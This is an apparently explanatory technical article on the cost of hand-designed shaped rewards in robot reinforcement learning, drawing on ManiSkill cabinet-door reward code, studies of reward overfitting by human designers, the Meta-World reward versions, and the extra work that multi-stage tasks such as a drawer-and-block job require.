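# The cost of hand-designed shaped rewards in robot reinforcement learning

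## Background: how a robot learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its only measure of how well it is doing. When the program controls a robot, somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that calculates this number from what happened. Engineers often write it by hand so that it gives the robot credit for partial progress, such as moving its gripper closer to a door handle, as well as for finishing the task. This is called a shaped reward, and it can enable a robot to learn a task it otherwise couldn't. But writing one takes skill and usually several revisions, and sometimes the robot still doesn't improve.

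### The training loop

*ManiSkill* (Mu, Ling and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare methods. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot has to open a specific door on a cabinet. The robot is a moving platform with one arm and 13 joints in all.

At each time step, the robot receives the state, which here includes its joint angles and the angle of the door. It then outputs an action, which is a target value for each joint's controller. The simulator computes the physics and returns a new state and a reward. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy. In current work it is usually a neural network whose weights start out random, so the robot's first movements are random too. A training algorithm uses the record of states, actions and rewards to adjust the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

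Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats a robot's motors and linkages as part of the environment rather than the learner. The computation of the reward also belongs to the environment, because it defines the task and the learner must not be able to change it at will.

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a reset until the robot succeeds or reaches a time limit called the horizon. Mu, Ling and colleagues set the horizon at 200 steps. Their simulator gives the robot a new position and orientation at each reset, so memorising a sequence of movements is not enough.

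Training tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, and usually discounts later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and was 0.95 for the cabinet tasks. At that setting, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps ahead adds about 0.08 to the return, and one 100 steps ahead adds about 0.006. Discounting therefore favours quick solutions, but it also makes a reward at the end of a long task add very little to the return at the beginning.

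The program uses a random number generator to set the robot's initial weights, exploratory actions and starting positions. The number that starts the generator is called the random seed. Two runs with the same reward function but different seeds can produce one good policy and one useless one, so a single run is weak evidence about a reward. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) averaged 30 runs for each reward they tried on a simulated arm. Five runs is more usual for more demanding tasks, and Mu, Liu and Su (2024) used five for cabinet doors in *DrS*.

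Every run has a training budget. Mu, Ling and colleagues allowed two million steps per cabinet, or about 10,000 episodes if each one lasts the full 200 steps. Their simulator ran at roughly 112 steps a second on a desktop machine, so two million steps would take about five hours without parallel copies. Budgets are tighter on physical robots. Vasan and colleagues trained four of them from camera images in two to three hours each.

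### Two rewards for one door

In *ManiSkill*, the robot succeeds when the door has reached 90% of its range and then stays still for a while. The simplest reward function returns 1 when this condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, one that changes only when the robot completes the task. Vasan and colleagues used a variant that gives a reward of −1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal, so faster solutions score higher. This variant is still sparse because the reward stays at −1 whatever the robot does before reaching the goal.

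A sparse reward is attractive because it is hard to get wrong. Sutton and Barto argue that a reward should express what the designer wants done and leave out how to do it. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and still lose the game.

A shaped reward ignores that advice on purpose. The one that Mu, Ling and colleagues wrote for cabinets has three stages. The robot first loses reward in proportion to the distance between gripper and handle. Once the gripper is close enough, the reward rises with the opening angle of the door. When the door is open far enough, the reward falls with the door's speed, to encourage the robot to leave it at rest. The actual code has many more terms, but a toy version shows the structure:

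$$r = \begin{cases} -d & \text{gripper not yet at the handle} \\ 1 + p & \text{gripper at the handle, door not open enough} \\ 3 - v & \text{door open enough} \end{cases}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the handle in metres, *p* is the door's angle as a fraction of the angle required, and *v* is the door's speed, capped at 1. The constants are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
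|---|---|---|
| Gripper 0.5 m from the handle | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gripper 0.1 m from the handle | 0 | −0.1 |
| Gripper at the handle, door shut | 0 | 1 |
| Door halfway to the required angle | 0 | 1.5 |
| Door open enough, moving at 0.4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Door open enough and still | 1 | 3 |

Every reward in a later stage is higher than every reward in an earlier one. Mu, Ling and colleagues applied the same rule to their real reward so that the robot would not settle in an intermediate stage. They also let training episodes continue after success, so once the door is open and motionless, the robot keeps receiving the highest reward until time runs out.

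"Dense" is a broader term than "shaped". A dense reward is any reward that varies from step to step, regardless of its source. For instance, a small penalty for jerky motion is dense, but it doesn't reward progress towards opening a door. A shaped reward is a dense reward designed to guide learning, by a human engineer unless otherwise stated.

This guidance can change which policy is best. The toy reward favors going to the handle, even though pulling the door open by its edge would also count as success. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form, leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes in adopting it for real robots. An ordinary sum of hand-picked terms does not guarantee this.

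### Why chance so rarely finds a sparse reward

A training algorithm improves a policy by comparing outcomes. If every episode so far has returned 0, the outcomes are all the same and give the algorithm no basis for changing the policy in one direction rather than another. Learning from a sparse reward therefore cannot properly start until the robot has succeeded at least once by accident.

How long that takes depends on how many sub-goals the robot must complete in a row. Suppose a task has *k* sub-goals, and random exploration completes each one with probability 0.1 once the earlier ones are done. It then completes the whole task with probability 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>, or once in 10<sup>*k*</sup> episodes on average. With four sub-goals, that is once in 10,000 episodes, which is the whole budget of a *ManiSkill* run. About 37% of such runs would end without a single success. A fifth sub-goal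 would raise the average wait to 100,000 episodes.

A single lucky success also gives a robot little to learn from. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times an untrained policy reaches the goal predicts fairly well whether training with a sparse reward will work. For their real robots, they looked for at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. With 200-step episodes, that would be one success in every ten episodes, the same rate as in the single-sub-goal case above.

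The figure of 0.1 is assumed for convenience, and it is far too high for some sub-goals. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) describes random actions as extremely unlikely to grasp a block. It also says that the difficulty of finding a non-zero reward grows exponentially with the length of the task, as in the calculation above. In an extreme case from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified shelf, and two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO, a standard training algorithm, ran for a billion frames without finding a reward.

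For other tasks 0.1 is too pessimistic, because the robot can skip sub-goals that the engineer thought necessary. Mu, Liu and Su removed all single-door cabinets from their experiments because a robot can open them by kicking the side of the door, and readily learns to do so from a sparse reward.

A shaped reward can reward the robot just for reaching the handle. The robot can then learn that step before it has ever moved the door, and start exploring the next sub-goal from there. In the ideal case, the waits for a lucky first success add up instead of multiplying, so four sub-goals at ten episodes each mean about 40 episodes of waiting instead of 10,000. Real training needs far more than 40 episodes because the robot must also master each step, but engineers write shaped rewards to get this reduction in waiting. *MIMEx* (2023) shows how much a single term can matter. A simulated arm trained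 with the full dense reward learned to pick up an object in over 80% of attempts, but the same learner failed completely when one term was removed.

People also shape rewards out of habit. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to set up a learner that had to find food and water in a small grid world. Every algorithm on offer could learn the task from the sparse reward, but 97% of the participants still used a shaped one.

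Directed exploration is an alternative to shaping. Ecoffet and colleagues solved their shelf task with the sparse reward by storing promising states and restarting exploration from them, and the resulting policies succeeded in 99% of trials. However, they returned to those states by restoring saved simulator states, which is impossible on a physical robot. Less directed exploration has done worse. In the *DISCOVER* (2025) experiments, standard methods that reward curiosity never reached the target within the allowed number of episodes, while a method that chose its own intermediate goals did.

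According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent robotics projects use only sparse rewards, and much of the field's attention has moved to fine-tuning policies already trained on other data. Sparse rewards may work in this setting because a pretrained policy already succeeds some of the time. If it completes each of four sub-goals 70% of the time, it completes the whole task in about one episode out of four, which is often enough to learn from. Slow learning is still a complaint. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes sparse rewards as widely used on real robots but often wasteful of experience, because the robot gets no feedback until it completes the task.

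Instead of using a bare success test or a hand-written sum of terms, the engineer can describe the task in a formal language, such as temporal logic. The description states which sub-goals the robot must reach, in what order, and what it must avoid. Software then computes the reward from that description.

### What a shaped reward costs

The obvious drawback of a dense reward is the time it takes to design. A sparse reward takes almost none, since a simulator that can detect success already contains it. Mu, Liu and Su report that the dense reward for the cabinet door in *ManiSkill* took over a month to design.

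Engineers spend much of that time waiting for training runs, which also use computing time. They can seldom tell from reading a reward function whether a robot will learn from it, so they usually train a policy, look at what it does, revise the reward and train again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Participants in the grid-world study tried an average of 4.1 different rewards in one-hour sessions. Testing four candidate rewards for the cabinet door, with five seeds each and five hours per run, would take 100 hours of simulation.

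Most tuning runs produce policies that nobody keeps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods, describes a language model that proposed eight rewards for a simulated button-pressing task. Each reward was used to train a policy for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89% of attempts. A designer who runs such a search expects some poor policies and learns something from them.

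Another kind of loss occurs when the designer has settled on a reward but the run still doesn't produce a working policy. Mu, Ling and colleagues had this problem when they trained a robot to open drawers, using the same three-stage reward design as for doors. After a million training steps on one cabinet, the robot succeeded every time. The success rate was 82% when it had to learn five cabinets at once, 2% with ten, and zero with twenty. They then trained a separate policy for each cabinet, but still had to repeat a few runs in which the robot succeeded less than 30% of the time.

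## Writing and tuning one shaped reward

To write a shaped reward, an engineer picks quantities that indicate progress, turns each into a bounded term, weights the terms, and decides which stages of the task each one applies to. Most of the effort goes into the rounds of training and revision that follow.

### From a task to a formula

A program must be able to measure each quantity at every time step. A simulator stores the exact position and speed of every object, so for a cabinet door the engineer can use quantities such as the door's angle, its speed and the distance from gripper to handle. On a physical robot, each of these needs a sensor or an estimate from camera images.

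Raw measurements make awkward terms because they come in different units and some have no natural limit. A common remedy is to choose a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* and rescale everything between them:

$$n(x;\,l,u) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{x-l}{u-l}\right)\right)$$

The result is 0 at or below the lower limit and 1 at or above the upper one. For example, if the limits for a door's opening speed are −0.1 and 0.5 radians per second, a motionless door scores 0.17 and a door opening at 0.2 scores 0.5. Any speed above 0.5 scores 1, so the robot gains nothing by opening the door faster than that.

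Some quantities need a nonlinear reward term. In another *ManiSkill* task, a two-armed robot lifts a bucket with a ball in it onto a platform. Mu, Ling and colleagues penalised the logarithm of the bucket's tilt as well as the tilt itself. The logarithmic term rewards going from 2° to 1° as much as going from 20° to 10°, so correcting small errors still raises the reward noticeably.

The designer must then choose the weights, and a first guess can be too large or too small by a large factor. In *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu (2020) trained a simulated arm to pick up a block and carry it to a target. One of their rewards penalised the gripper's distance from the target along each of the three axes, and it worked best after they made the penalties ten times larger. Another applied a fixed penalty for each axis on which the gripper had not yet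 reached the target. They had to make these penalties ten times smaller because the arm tended not to move vertically at all under the original ones. With the corrected weights, training levelled off after about 400 epochs (rounds of training) for the distance penalties and about 700 for the fixed ones, compared with 650 for the default sparse reward. They report only one time per reward, so the random seed may account for some of the difference.

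The same problem arises with more complicated robots, whose rewards have more terms. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a humanoid that must walk to a heavy object, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly. Too much weight on any one of these destabilises the behaviour.

Stage conditions switch reward terms on and off, since it makes little sense to reward the door's speed before the robot has hold of the handle. Mu, Ling and colleagues gave later stages higher rewards and tried to keep the reward smooth at the transitions between stages.

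Then the engineer has to find out whether the reward works. Reinforcement learning took hours on these tasks, so Mu, Ling and colleagues first ran a planner, a program that uses the simulator to search directly for a sequence of actions with a high return. With 20 processors, a successful search took no more than 15 minutes. Planning is a quick way to catch a bad reward, but a successful search covers only one starting position and doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn the task from many. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes choosing between candidate rewards by measuring how closely each one's ranking of trajectories matches that of an expert in the task.

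After training, someone has to watch how the robot behaves. Mu, Ling and colleagues recorded videos of trained policies and watched them to see why they succeeded or failed, and whether they took unintended shortcuts. A success rate or total return can't replace this because, as Lee and colleagues point out, very different failures can produce similar numbers.

The engineer often turns what they learn this way into another reward term. The *ManiSkill* reward for pushing a swivel chair includes a term for whether the chair is moving toward the target, which its designers found critical. For the bucket, they added a term that rewards the robot for putting its two grippers on opposite sides, because the robot had great difficulty learning to lift without such help.

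### The cabinet-door reward in ManiSkill2

ManiSkill2, the successor to the 2021 benchmark, has a newer version of the cabinet-door reward, and its code is public. Three terms apply throughout the episode:

- The first subtracts twice the average distance, in metres, between the robot's two fingers and the handle.
- The second checks whether the handle is between the fingers. It looks at a set of points midway between them and finds the one deepest inside the handle. The term is 0 if that point is at least 4 mm deep, and falls to −1 if it is 1 cm or more outside.
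- The third compares the hand's orientation with two orientations that suit the handle, and subtracts up to 3 points in proportion to the smaller angle.

The code adds a constant of −7 and then a bonus *b* that depends on the stage. With *d* for the average distance, *s* for the depth of the deepest point and θ for the angle, the reward is

$$r = -2d + \big(n(s;\,-0.01,\,0.004) - 1\big) - \frac{3\theta}{\pi} - 7 + b$$

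$$b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{not holding the handle} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,p + 1.5\,n(u;\,-0.1,\,0.5) & \text{holding it, door not open enough} \\ 4.5 - v - 0.5\,\omega + m & \text{holding it, door open enough} \end{cases}$$

Here *p* is the door's angle as a fraction of the angle required, and *u* is the door's opening speed. In the last line, *v* and ω are the door's speed and rotation speed, and *m* is 1 if both are low and 0 otherwise. The robot counts as holding the handle when both fingers are within 1 cm of the handle and the point midway between the fingers lies inside it.

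The formula gives these values, assuming a perfect grasp wherever the robot holds the handle:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hand 0.5 m from the handle and turned 90° from a good grasp | −10.5 |
| Hand 0.1 m from the handle, correctly turned | −8.2 |
| Holding the handle, door shut | −6.25 |
| Holding the handle, door halfway and opening at 0.5 rad/s | −4.75 |
| Holding the handle, door open enough, moving at 0.2 m/s and 0.5 rad/s | −2.95 |
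| Holding the handle, door open enough and still | −1.5 |
| Door open enough and still, hand 0.1 m from the handle | −8.2 |

Some numbers in the reward are there only to compensate for others. When the door passes the required angle, the robot stops earning the term for opening speed, which is worth up to 1.5 points. To make up for this, the designers added 1.5 to the constant for the final stage, explaining in a code comment that it is for a smooth transition. Without it, the robot's reward would barely rise when it opened the door far enough.

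The last row of the table is more surprising. An open, motionless door meets the benchmark's definition of success however the robot opened it. But if the robot isn't holding the handle, this reward gives it no credit for the door, and the total is lower than for holding the handle of a shut door. Mu, Liu and Su describe the final stage of the task as letting go of the handle and keeping the door steady. Under this code, letting go reduces the reward by at least 5.5 points per step, so a robot that maximises the reward will keep holding the handle. This does no harm if the aim is just to open the door, but it would if the robot needed its hand for something else afterwards.

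Mu, Liu and Su use this reward to show how much work hand design takes. They count more than 100 lines of code and 10 candidate terms. Each term has one to four hyperparameters, which are numbers such as weights and limits that the engineer sets and training does not change, and there are more than 20 in total. At least one was still in doubt when the code was released. In a comment beside the door-angle term, a developer asks whether its lower limit of 0 is a problem. Mu, Liu and Su's method learns most of the reward from data and needs only two hand-written tests of which stage the robot has reached.

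The figure of over a month for designing this reward is less reliable than the line count. It is the benchmark authors' recollection, reported by Mu, Liu and Su in a paper arguing for an alternative to hand design. Mu and Su also co-wrote the original benchmark paper, so they were in a good position to know, but they don't say how many people worked on the reward or for how many hours. The work also produced rewards for all 82 doors on 52 cabinets, which Mu, Ling and colleagues generated from a single template in the 2021 benchmark.

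### Why people tune by hand

The engineer could instead have a computer try every combination of values. Suppose every number is settled except six weights, and the engineer wants to try a low, medium and high value for each. That makes 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 settings. With four seeds per setting and two hours per run, the search takes 5,832 hours, or 243 days on one machine. A laboratory with 50 machines could finish in five days.

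No laboratory could do the same for the whole cabinet-door reward. Trying three values for each of 20 hyperparameters would mean testing 3<sup>20</sup> settings, or about 3.5 billion. At eight hours of simulation per setting, the search would take about three million years.

Changing one number at a time takes far fewer hours. Trying two alternative values for each of the 20 hyperparameters, while keeping the others at a first guess, gives 41 settings including the original, or 328 hours with the same seeds and run length. An engineer watching the robot can skip most of these too. If the hand hovers next to the handle without closing on it, the engineer will look at the grasping terms first and leave the door-speed limits alone.

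This approach misses improvements that require two numbers to change together. Suppose the engineer raises the weight on opening speed from 1.5 to 4 but leaves the other constants in the cabinet-door reward unchanged. A door moving at full speed just short of the required angle now earns −2.0, and the reward drops to −2.95 when the door passes that angle. The robot does worse, and the engineer concludes that raising the weight was a mistake, although it might have helped with a larger constant for the final stage. The designers of the ManiSkill2 code avoided this problem by calculating the constant from the weight, which they could do only because they knew the two were connected.

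Reward weights also interact with the training algorithm's hyperparameters, which engineers often tune separately. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that the best weight on a distance term depended strongly on the hyperparameters, while the best weights on velocity terms depended on them less. An automated search over weights and hyperparameters together matched or beat a search over either alone, and its policies varied much less in quality. Such a search samples promising combinations instead of covering a grid, so it can be practical when a full grid would take too many runs. It still needs many training runs and a reliable measure of success, and it can only adjust terms that someone has already written.

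### How trial and error fits a reward to one algorithm

If the best weights depend on the algorithm, an engineer who tunes a reward with one algorithm may end up with a reward that works well only with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They looked for it in the food-and-water grid world, first by brute force and then in the rewards people had written.

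The learner in this world is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and ranked them by the learner's score. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, the learner wasn't hungry for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 6 at 0.99.

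Most of those 5,196 functions were mechanical combinations that no engineer would choose, so the researchers also tested 107 written by participants in their study. The ranking of these functions also changed with the algorithm. Across six pairs of algorithms, the highest correlation was 0.25, and the other five were between −0.08 and 0.13. Each score averaged only ten runs, so random variation lowers these correlations, but it can't explain the most extreme cases. With one reward function, the learner stayed fed for 46 steps per episode under the DDQN algorithm and almost none under A2C. In 30 new runs of each, the figures were about 28 and 3. The gap shrank, as expected for a case chosen for its extreme result, but it was still large.

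The 30 participants were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities. Each chose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and could win a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. Twenty-eight tried more than one reward, so trial and error was about as common here as in the survey of experts.

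Booth and colleagues could check 22 participants for overfitting and found it in 15 of them (68%). These 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did better than their final submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was fairly low, at 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes, or four extra fed steps per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger. One participant dropped a reward that kept a DDQN learner fed for 28 steps per episode and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2.

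More than half of participants (53%) also made a more basic mistake. Their final reward would have led even a perfect learner to do something they didn't want in at least one layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues trace this to how people chose the numbers. Most participants scored each situation by how good it was, without working out what the scores would add up to over an episode. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, because walking to the food would mean risking a long, thirsty trip back at −1 per step.

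Participants could easily miss the mistake if they happened to train with food and water in neighbouring corners. In those layouts, 83% of the submitted rewards worked, compared with 47% when food and water were in opposite corners.

These percentages come from a grid world and from people, mostly students, who had one hour. A robotics team with a month might catch more of its errors, but it would also have 20 numbers to get right instead of four, and each test would take hours instead of minutes.

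### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

Overfitting matters beyond a single project when many researchers use the same hand-written reward to compare algorithms. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated arm, which researchers use to train one policy to do many tasks. Its designers shaped the rewards so that existing algorithms could learn each task individually. They also wanted the rewards to be similar in structure and size across tasks, since an algorithm that learns many tasks at once tends to favour those with the largest rewards.

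The benchmark's developers later overwrote these rewards with a new set, and researchers kept comparing results obtained with the old rewards to those obtained with the new. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reconstructed both versions in *Meta-World+* and ran the same algorithms on each.

The designers derived the first set of rewards, V1, from a single reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. That reward led the arm through six steps, from positioning the open gripper above the object to lowering the object onto the goal. For other tasks, they deleted the steps that didn't apply. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others no amount of training produced a policy that often succeeded. In the pick-and-place task, the reward started slightly below zero and rose to around 1,200 per step.

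For V2, the developers wrote 50 mostly separate rewards, none of which pays more than 10 per step. They described each task as a set of geometric conditions, such as the gripper being close to the object, and gave each condition a value between 0 and 1 for how nearly the arm satisfied it. Where two conditions *a* and *b* must both hold, they combined the values with a formula called the Hamacher product:

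$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

If *a* is 1, the result is *b*, so a condition that the arm already satisfies has no further effect on the reward. If both are 0.5, the result is 0.33, which is lower than either value.

The tuning was still trial and error. When a task didn't train well enough, the developers added conditions until PPO could learn it. After this tuning, PPO reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million steps. The developers also found that PPO did significantly better with a maximum reward of 10 than with a maximum of 1. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, so the only reason to use the larger maximum is that it helps the algorithm train.

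The V2 rewards seem to work for algorithms other than PPO, even though they were tuned until PPO succeeded and, by Booth and colleagues' argument, might have suited little else. Every multi-task algorithm that McLean and colleagues tested was built on SAC, and each did better on V2 than on V1, though the size of the improvement varied a great deal. The table gives success rates in percent on a set of ten tasks. The published figures are the ones that Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo printed side by side in 2024, when they introduced the algorithm MOORE.

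| Algorithm | Published | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published 17-point lead over Soft Modularization comes from comparing a MOORE result on the V2 reward with a Soft Modularization result on the V1 reward. Soft Modularization is slightly ahead when both train on V2 and ten points ahead when both train on V1. Changing the reward shifts PaCo's result by 47 points, more than any difference between algorithms on the same reward. The comparison between MOORE and Soft Modularization is less clear on the full set of 50 tasks, because McLean and colleagues report two V2 results for MOORE, 65.3% and 72.0%, against 65.8% for Soft Modularization.

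They attribute this to the way SAC and its relatives learn by predicting future reward, which is harder when one task gives rewards a hundred times larger than another. The prediction error was indeed much larger on V1. Two other algorithms learn differently and have to adapt to new tasks. One did about equally well on both versions, while the other did much worse on V1, probably because it also receives the unscaled reward as an input.

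The published success rate for PCGrad, another multi-task algorithm, is 90% on the ten tasks, but McLean and colleagues got only 70.5%. They suspect that the original experiment used an early version of the benchmark that no longer exists. Their release lets users choose between the two sets of rewards.

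## Why ordered sub-goals add work

Opening a cabinet door is a short task, but its reward needed more than 20 hand-set numbers. Many household jobs are longer. For example, a robot might have to open a drawer, pick up a block from the table, place it inside, release it and close the drawer. The steps must happen in this order because the block can't go into a closed drawer and the drawer can't close while the robot's hand is inside.

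### From one reach to a full drawer task

The first movement is easy to reward on its own. To teach the robot to bring its gripper to the drawer handle, an engineer can subtract the distance between them from the reward and count the attempt as a success when that distance falls below 2 cm. That takes one term, one weight and one threshold.

If the designer rewards the whole task the same way, by subtracting the distance from the block to the inside of the drawer, the robot could earn most of the reward by pushing the block against the front of the closed drawer. *ReinboT* (2025), a method for training robots that follow written instructions, warns that such a reward sends the robot straight towards the final state and makes it fail when there are several sub-goals, so it rewards each sub-goal separately. *GORDON* (2026), which learns rewards from demonstrations, reports that one reward for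 the whole task is enough for single-stage tasks but generally not for long ones.

Every added stage needs the same kinds of parts. In *InterEvolve* (2026), where an AI agent edits reward programs for a humanoid robot, a stage consists of code that scores the current state, a condition that ends the stage, and the weights and thresholds that both use. For the drawer, an engineer would have to write at least the following:

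| Sub-goal | New reward terms | What can go wrong on the way in |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the handle | Distance from gripper to handle | The arm bumps into the drawer |
| Open the drawer | Grip on the handle; how far the drawer is open | The gripper closes beside the handle |
| Pick up the block | Distance from gripper to block; grip on the block; height of the block | The arm pushes the drawer shut as it leaves |
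| Place it inside | Distance from block to a point inside the drawer | The block hits the front of the drawer |
| Release | How far the gripper is open | The block falls outside the drawer |
| Close the drawer | Distance from gripper to drawer front; how far the drawer is closed | The drawer closes on the hand |

That makes ten terms with ten weights. Each of the six sub-goals also needs a test with at least one threshold, and the engineer needs five constants to make the reward higher in later stages than in earlier ones. The engineer now has to choose at least 21 numbers instead of two.

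Hand-designed rewards can have many terms for each sub-goal. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) trained a simulated mobile robot on separate skills, four of which together make up one task: opening a drawer, picking up an object, placing it and closing a drawer. The reward formulas for these four skills have 10, 9, 9 and about 10 terms. Of these roughly 38 terms, 18 are penalties, mostly for mishaps such as grasping the wrong handle, colliding with something or dropping the object.

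### Lingering in a stage that pays well

If a stage pays well enough, the robot does best by never leaving it. Suppose that hovering at the handle earns 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and 200 steps remain. A robot that stays there until time runs out collects

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{199} = \frac{1 - 0.99^{200}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 86.6$$

If the episode ends on success, the final bonus has to make up for the reward that the robot gives up by finishing. Suppose 200 steps remain, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot can earn 1 per step by hovering. If it needs 50 steps to finish and keeps earning 1 per step until then, it gives up 150 steps of reward, so the bonus must be more than 77.9. If it earns nothing during those 50 steps, it gives up all 200 steps of reward, and the bonus must be more than 143. With a bonus of 10, the best policy in either case would still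 be to hover.

The engineer can instead let the episode continue after success, as Mu, Ling and colleagues did, and keep paying. Let $c_k$ be the reward per step in stage *k*. Moving to the next stage takes *n* steps, during which the robot earns *m* per step, and *T* steps remain in all. Moving on is worth more than staying if

$$m(1-\gamma^n) + c_{k+1}(\gamma^n - \gamma^T) > c_k(1-\gamma^T)$$

If the robot loses no reward on the way, so that $m = c_k$, this simplifies to $c_{k+1} > c_k$, which means each stage must give a larger reward than the last.

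If the reward dips while the robot moves between stages, a slightly higher reward in the next stage isn't enough to make the move worthwhile. Suppose the robot receives no reward for 20 steps while it lets go of the handle and reaches for the block. With 200 steps left, the next stage's reward must be at least 1.27 times the current one. With 40 steps left, it must be 2.2 times as large, and with 20 left, no increase is large enough.

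These conditions assume that the robot has already learned the next stage's reward. A robot that is still exploring may not have, so designers often use the stricter rule from the cabinet rewards, where the reward ranges of different stages don't overlap. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_stack_cube* follows this rule in a task where one arm moves a green cube to a target and another stacks a blue cube on top. The reward is at most 0.5 until the second arm grips the blue cube. It is then 2.5 to 3 while the first arm moves the green cube, 4 to 7 while the second arm brings the blue cube over, and 8 to 9 once both cubes are in place. The reward is 10 when both arms have let go.

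Another remedy is to reward changes in distance instead of closeness, which is potential-based shaping without the discount factor. The drawer-opening reward in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* gives 2 points for every metre the gripper moves closer to the handle. Covering half a metre earns 1 point whether it takes ten steps or a hundred. The robot gets no points for hovering near the handle and loses the points it gained if it backs away.

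The same reward adds a bonus of 1 for grasping the handle and 2.5 for success, and success ends the episode. The formula doesn't show whether the robot gets the grasping bonus once or at every step. Episodes last up to 200 steps, so at a discount of 0.99 a bonus at every step would add up to as much as 86.6, far more than the 2.5 for success, and the robot would hold the handle without opening the drawer. The reward in the study by Booth and colleagues that would have kept a learner drinking forever had the same fault.

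### Keeping a record of progress

A reward function normally depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing it again. The freezer door is shut at the beginning and at the end, so its position alone doesn't show whether the task is finished or hasn't started.

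The drawer task avoids this problem if the program can read the block's position. When the drawer is shut, the robot has yet to start if the block is on the table and has finished if the block is inside. But if the robot only has to open the drawer, look inside with its camera and close it, everything ends up where it was before. The engineer then has to add a variable that the program sets when the robot has looked inside and clears at the next reset.

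The policy needs this variable as an input too. Otherwise the robot would receive the same observation before and after the inspection, even though it should open the drawer in one case and leave it alone in the other. A policy that maps each observation to an action can't do both. Camacho and colleagues point out that when the reward depends on history, the best policy may not be of this kind.

A fixed order makes the record of completed sub-goals smaller. For six sub-goals, a counter from 0 to 6 is enough. If the robot may complete them in any order, the record needs a yes-or-no digit for each, which gives 64 combinations. *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2018) describes a shaped reward for an arm that had to reach three regions. The reward needed four cases for a fixed order and about twice as many for any order. Both versions used three yes-or-no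 digits, which record the regions the arm has reached but not the order in which it reached them.

The engineer also has to decide what happens if the robot undoes its progress, for example if the drawer slides shut while the arm is reaching for the block. In *InterEvolve*, a stage that has ended stays ended, which for the drawer would mean rewarding the robot for carrying the block to a closed drawer. The code for the two-armed stacking task recalculates the stage at every step, so the robot's reward falls when it loses progress, giving it an incentive to redo the lost work. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* ends the episode as a failure if an opened drawer closes again.

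Learned rewards also need memory. *RoboLongR* (2026) estimates progress from all the camera images so far, rather than just the latest, to check whether the robot has met the prerequisites for its current step.

### When the right action becomes the wrong one

In the drawer task, the gripper should be closed while the robot pulls the handle, open as it moves to the block, closed while it carries the block and open again to release it. A single term that rewards a closed gripper would help in only two of these four stages and do harm in the others. The engineer has to use the stage tests to switch the term on and off, and if a test is wrong, the term rewards the opposite of what the engineer intended.

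The thresholds in these tests therefore have to be right. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, a drawer counts as open when it is within 5 cm of its 45 cm target. If the robot lets go at 39 cm, the episode ends as a failure, but if it lets go at 40 cm, it earns a bonus of 1. The designers also restricted the gripper so that it can't open during the picking skill, or close again after releasing the object in the placing skill. This gives the robot less to learn, but it can't pick up an object again that lands in the wrong place.

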